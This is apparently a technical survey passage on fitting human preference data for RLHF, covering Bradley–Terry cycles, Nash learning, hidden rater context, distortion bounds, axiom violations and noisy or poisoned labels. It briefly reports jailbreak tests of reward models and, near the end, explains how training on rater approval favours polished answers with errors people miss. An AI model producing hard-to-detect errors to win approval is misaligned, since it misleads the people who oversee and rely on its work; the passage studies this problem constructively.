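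A dataset can contradict the model without containing a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes weaker conditions. Strong stochastic transitivity only requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time, and weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%. Bradley–Terry implies the strong condition, so a rate of 60% would rule the model out even though the order of the three responses is clear.

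Counting cycles can also overstate how badly the model fits. If three responses are equally good and each comparison is a coin toss, a quarter of triples will form cycles on average. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Near-ties alone could produce rates like these, and because the judges were AI models, the rates are weak evidence about human raters.

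Pooling judgements from different raters can create cycles even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found this pattern in language models' own choices, and used a mixture of orderings to recover the separate preferences behind the cycle.

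Pooling can't explain every cycle. In any consistent ranking, at most two of the statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A" are true, so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. The rates in the first example add up to 210%, so some individual raters must have circular preferences, unless different people judged different pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says such cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, a rater might judge A against B on accuracy but B against C on tone.

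### Borda winners and von Neumann winners

When no reward function fits, the fitted rewards still rank the responses. If every pair gets the same number of comparisons and each response may have any reward, this ranking is the Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate. At the maximum of the likelihood, the predicted number of wins for each response equals its actual number. The predicted number, Σ σ(r − r_b) over all responses b, rises with the response's own reward r, so the response with the most wins gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

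The Borda winner can lose to another response head to head. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts red first. But three of the five people put blue first, so blue would win if green were removed. The fitted order depends on which other responses are in the dataset.

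A von Neumann winner, the mixture that Dudík and colleagues proposed, wins at least half its duels against every rival. In the colour example, it always chooses blue. In the symmetric cycle, it is an equal mixture of A, B and C. If A instead beats B 90% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time, A is the Borda winner, with an average win rate of 65%. The von Neumann winner chooses C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, because a policy that always chose A would lose to C 60% of the time.

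Training a language model towards this mixture is called Nash learning from human feedback, because the mixture is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each try to win the duel. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if one response beats each of the others by majority vote, Nash learning finds it, while ordinary RLHF may not.

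*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds a KL penalty for each player and builds a confidence set over preference functions instead of rewards. A preference function takes two responses and returns the probability that the first wins. The set contains every candidate function whose squared differences from the best-fitting function's predictions, summed over the comparisons in the data, total at most log(N/δ), where N is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 17. After 1,000 comparisons per pair in the symmetric cycle, a function that predicts 50% everywhere has a total of about 120, so the set excludes it. The method then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case win rate over all rivals and all functions in the set.

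This caution requires data comparing the best policy with every rival. Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide it. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the answers of two Gemma models, which means that one model's answers are extremely unlikely under the other. They therefore recommend collecting new comparisons during training. They also found that a model that takes both answers as input together predicts preferences about as well as a Bradley–Terry model on chat and safety, and better on reasoning (80.7% against 74.2% with a 2-billion-parameter base model).

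### A linear model that allows cycles

The generalised bilinear preference model, which Lee and colleagues used in their February 2026 work on penalties other than KL, keeps known features but gives up the reward:

P(first wins) = σ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂), with Θᵀ = −Θ

The condition on the matrix Θ, called skew-symmetry, makes the score change sign when the two responses swap places. The linear Bradley–Terry model is a special case if one feature is constant. The symmetric cycle results when A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle and the score is 0.98 times the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. Each score around the cycle is then 0.85, which gives a win rate of 70%.

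The score is linear in the entries of Θ, so it can still be fitted by logistic regression, and the confidence sets for linear rewards still apply, with products of features in place of feature differences. But an embedding with 4,096 entries gives Θ about 8.4 million free entries to estimate, compared with 4,096 weights for a linear reward. Lee and colleagues reduce the effective number of unknowns by assuming that Θ has low rank. For greedy sampling, they prove a regret bound of order d²√T or d⁴(log T)², whichever is smaller, leaving out factors for coverage and the strength of the penalty. Regret here is how far the policy's penalised win rate against its strongest opponent falls below one half.

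A small bilinear model can represent a cycle but not a response that beats every member of it. On the circle, a response beats only those less than 180° ahead of it, and no half-circle contains A, B and C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding dimensions doesn't remove the problem, because for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member. The paper adds the ordinary difference in reward between the two responses to the bilinear score, so a good enough response can beat the whole cycle. On the RewardBench 2 test, this improved on both Bradley–Terry and the purely bilinear model, by 1.23% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The small gain suggests that cycles are not the main source of error on that test.

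Some developers keep Bradley–Terry and clean the data instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation and corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model trained on human-verified data. This works if the cycles come from mistakes, but it removes evidence of disagreement if they come from groups with different tastes.

### Raters who want different things

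Disagreement can mislead the learner without producing any cycle. Suppose 70% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 30% value A at 0 and B at 10. The share of choices that go to A is

0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−10) = 51.2%

The fitted reward is therefore 0.05 higher for A than for B. After about 15,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for this gap usually excludes zero, so the learner ranks A above B at that confidence level. But B's average value is 2.3 higher than A's (3.0 versus 0.7).

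The choices hardly depend on how much the minority cares:

| Minority's value for B | Share of choices for A | B's lead in average value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | −0.1 |
| 5 | 51.4% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 51.2% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 51.2% | 29.3 |

This happens because choice probabilities saturate. A rater who values B at 5 already chooses it more than 99% of the time, so valuing it more would barely change the rater's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for raters who always choose the response they value more. No deterministic method can always rank responses by their average value, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

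Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In one hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so training removes information that low-income students badly need.

Asking the same rater twice is a simple way to look for hidden context. In the example, two independent judgements of A and B would agree 72% of the time if they came from the same rater, but only 50% of the time if they came from different raters. If everyone shared one reward function, both rates would be 50%. A project that discards the raters' identities can't make this check. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings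 of at least three responses are necessary. If a team has many choices from each known rater, it can instead fit separate weights for each person, as Shen, Wu and colleagues did.

Siththaranjan and colleagues look for hidden context without identities. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and variance s², and the probability that A beats B is

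Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over a fixed list of reward values. From the fitted distributions, the team calculates r², the share of the variation in rewards that the responses themselves explain.

They tested DPL on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. For the normal-distribution version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the labels without recording which criterion each one used, which showed that the method had detected the missing criterion. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

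| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with normal distributions, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL with a list of values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

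Scoring each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution is pessimistic about disagreement rather than scarce data. The intervals from a confidence set shrink as labels accumulate, but these distributions stay wide as long as the criteria conflict. DPL still depends on varied comparisons. If the data compared only A and B, they would give a single win rate of 51%, which fits a small gap with little disagreement as well as a large gap with a lot of disagreement.

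### How much average value is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a ratio called distortion. It is the average value of the best possible policy divided by that of the learned policy, for the population of users that makes this ratio largest. Each user's judgements follow their own Bradley–Terry model, and rewards range from zero to G.

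Nash learning has a bounded distortion, and the proof is short. Take a user who gives one response reward u and another reward v. The user's margin is the probability of choosing the first minus the probability of choosing the second. For positive reward gaps, the curve of the margin lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope ½, and above the straight line to its value at G, which is m = 2σ(G) − 1. It follows that

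margin ≤ u/2 − (m/G)·v

Now let the first response come from the Nash policy and the second from the policy with the highest average value. Averaged over users, the Nash policy's margin is at least zero, because it never loses on average. Half its average value is therefore at least m/G times the best average value, and

distortion ≤ G/(2m)

The Nash bound on distortion is 1.3 for G = 2, 2.5 for G = 5 and 5.0 for G = 10. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less if each user supplies one comparison. For RLHF and DPO, the distortion is at least about G when G is large, twice the Nash bound, even without a KL limit. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in G, and under some ways of sampling the pairs it is unbounded.

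The result shows that Nash learning does better in the worst case, but not in every case. In the example with A and B, where G is 10, Nash learning would also choose A, because A wins 51% of the time. Both methods then have a ratio of 3.0/0.7, or about 4.3.

An assistant that knew enough about its users to tell the two groups apart could give each group its favourite answer and raise the average value to 3.7. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group gets rarer. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared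 with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. If the known groups have nothing to do with taste, the worst-case guarantee can't improve.

### The case for keeping Bradley–Terry

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the model doesn't require identical raters. Each rater may add a personal bias to the reward of each response and then always choose the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the pooled choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the shape of the variation between raters, the fitted order matches the order of average values if that variation is independent and has the same distribution for every response. The example with A and B breaks the same-distribution condition because the raters differ far more about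 B than about A.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since that is enough to pick the best one. They conclude that an ordinary classifier can replace Bradley–Terry, and compared the two in more than 12,000 training runs. This argument addresses objections to the exact shape of the curve, but not cases where pooling gets the order wrong. The order is also not enough for training with a KL penalty, which uses the size of the gaps between rewards.

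A stronger defence is that average value may not be the right target. The minority's value of 10 means only that those raters almost never choose A. Concluding that they care ten times as much requires assuming that everyone's judgements are equally noisy, and comparisons can't separate strong feelings from consistent judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that following the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A team that thinks each person should have one vote may prefer A, which more people want. The Pell Grant case is harder to defend this way, because the evidence for the minority's greater need comes from outside the comparisons.

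### When everyone agrees and the fit does not

Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the reward should rank it higher. This doesn't involve comparing one person's feelings with another's. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can violate this requirement.

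Their example starts with three responses, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). We can call the features length and warmth, measured from some standard answer. Two-thirds of the raters like both, with weights (1, 1). The rest dislike length and don't care about warmth, with weights (−1, 0). Raters always choose the response they value more, so the two groups rank the three responses in opposite orders. The Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.47 and warmth a weight of exactly zero. Every rater would prefer a slightly shorter and warmer response than the third, with features (−0.1, 0.2), because they value it at 0.1 and the third at 0. But its fitted reward is −0.05, which is lower than the third response's fitted reward of 0.

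Adding this unanimous comparison to the data may not remove the violation, because its feature difference is small and so it has little influence on the fit. Ge and colleagues construct datasets in which the violation remains. (A later paper found an incorrect value in their proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.) The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can express it. Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, based on how many other responses each response beats by majority, that satisfies both conditions. It assumes that each rater's own ranking comes from a linear reward.

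A more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem in general. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that violations can persist with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks whose weights are bounded. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that when the size of θ is limited, the fit mostly favours common comparisons and those with large feature differences. Disagreement limits the size of θ even if nobody sets a bound, because large weights make the losing side's choices very improbable.

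They also show that the choice of pairs can restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards. If the feature differences all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions, the fitted θ points along the average of the raters' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. The fitted reward must then rank one response above another whenever every rater prefers it, although majority consistency can still fail. In the example, θ would point along (0.14, 0.47), and the response that everyone prefers would rank higher. Real embeddings won't give perfectly uniform directions, but a team could reweight its pairs to get closer.

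Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, change the fitting method rather than the pairs. They allow each response a small correction to its linear reward, and penalise both the corrections and the unanimous or majority preferences that the linear part gets wrong. They use only the linear part to score new responses. On a dataset that records who gave each label, their method had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

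### Missing features and shared biases

A bias that all raters share causes no disagreement, so repeated labels can't reveal it. If every more complete answer in the running example was also longer, completeness might account for only 0.50 of the fitted weight of 0.99, and length for the other 0.49. The confidence interval would be the same.

The team can separate the effect of completeness from that of length by comparing answers that differ in completeness but have the same length. The more complete answer should win 73% of the time if completeness is worth 0.99, but only 62% if it is worth 0.50. About 200 such comparisons would usually be enough to tell which value is right. The team can test for flattery in the same way, by asking raters to compare two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they praise the user.

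Once length is a separate feature, the team can fit its weight and then set it to zero when scoring answers. Evaluators make a similar correction when they report length-controlled win rates, as Huang and colleagues did for their trained policies. Whether to remove a preference is a judgement about the raters that can't be made from the data. Some users want longer answers for good reasons, so removing all credit for length also penalises answers that needed the space.

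### Careless and hostile labels

Careless labels shrink the estimates of large reward gaps more than those of small ones. If 10% of labels are coin tosses, a response whose true reward is 5 higher than its rival's wins 94% of the time instead of 99.3%, and an ordinary fit estimates the gap as 2.8. A gap of 1 is estimated as 0.89, so a feature worth five times as much as another appears to be worth only about three times as much. The team can estimate the error rate by including a few pairs with an obvious winner, then add it to the model. Christiano and colleagues included an assumed rate of 10% in theirs.

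Hostile labels are harder to handle because an attacker can concentrate them where they do most damage, which is in directions with few comparisons. Di, He and Gu responded in 2025 with a dueling-bandit algorithm that limits the influence of uncertain comparisons. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, extends the method to labels that arrive late. Each comparison enters the likelihood with the weight

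ω = min(1, α / √(xᵀM⁻¹x))

where M is the weighted matrix of earlier comparisons and α is a setting. The square root is the width of the pair, so a pair in a well-tested direction has full weight and an unusual pair has less. One false label can then move the estimate by at most about α, in the units of the confidence set's radius. If an attacker can flip C labels, the radius has to grow by αC, and late labels add a similar term αD. For random delays, D is the average delay in rounds. For delays that an attacker chooses, it is the square root of their total.

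With α = √d/(C + D), the additional terms are no larger than the usual √d, and regret is of order

d(√T + C + D)

if the learner knows all the features when it chooses. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so 25 flipped labels add about a quarter to the bound, ignoring constants. Oh proves that a cost proportional to dC is unavoidable. In simulations with 25 false labels and delays averaging 100 rounds, the extended method had lower regret than the earlier one. The team has to guess C and D to set α.

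The weights don't depend on which response won, so a comparison gets the same weight whether its label is true or false. If each of the ten brevity comparisons in the running example had a weight of 0.32, the estimate would stay at 0.41, but the half-width of its interval would grow from 1.58 to 2.8. The method thus protects the learner mainly by making it less certain. It also reduces the influence of honest raters on unusual questions, such as the students who need the Pell Grant. Oh warns against filtering out minority feedback as if it were an attack.

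Raters may also misreport because they care about the outcome. In the colour example, the three people who like blue best could rank red last instead of second. Blue would then have 6 wins, green 5 and red 4, so the fitted reward would put blue first, though no single label would look wrong. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a method called Median-of-MLEs, under which raters gain little from such manipulation. The idea is that a median of separate estimates moves less than a pooled fit when a few people exaggerate.

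### Approval and quality

Even honest, careful raters who agree with one another can prefer a wrong answer. The biases that Sun and colleagues allow for cancel out only if they vary from rater to rater. If every rater finds a confident tone convincing, the fitted reward will be higher for answers with that tone.

Suppose A is a correct but awkward proof and B is a polished proof with a hidden error. A fifth of the raters notice the error and always choose A. The rest judge by appearance and choose B 70% of the time. B then wins 56% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.24 higher than A's. After 10,000 labels, the 95% interval for the gap is 0.20 to 0.28. This interval correctly describes these raters' preferences, but another 10,000 labels would only make it narrower, without shifting it towards a higher reward for the correct proof.

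Pessimism doesn't help, because even the lowest plausible gap favours B. Seeking out uncertain pairs doesn't help either, because the raters' approval of B is no longer uncertain. This is the method's most serious limit for alignment, because the answers raters can't check include those where a capable assistant's mistakes are hardest to notice. Training that rewards approval then favours errors people miss over errors they catch.

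Better checking can change the result even when collecting more labels doesn't. In this example, A starts to win once more than 29% of raters notice the error. If experts or better tools raised that share to 60%, B's win rate would fall to 28%. A team can measure the problem by mixing in prompts whose correct answers it knows, and including some responses with deliberate, well-hidden errors. The important figure is how often the whole interval favours the wrong answer. If this happens often, the team has little reason to trust narrow intervals on prompts that nobody can check.
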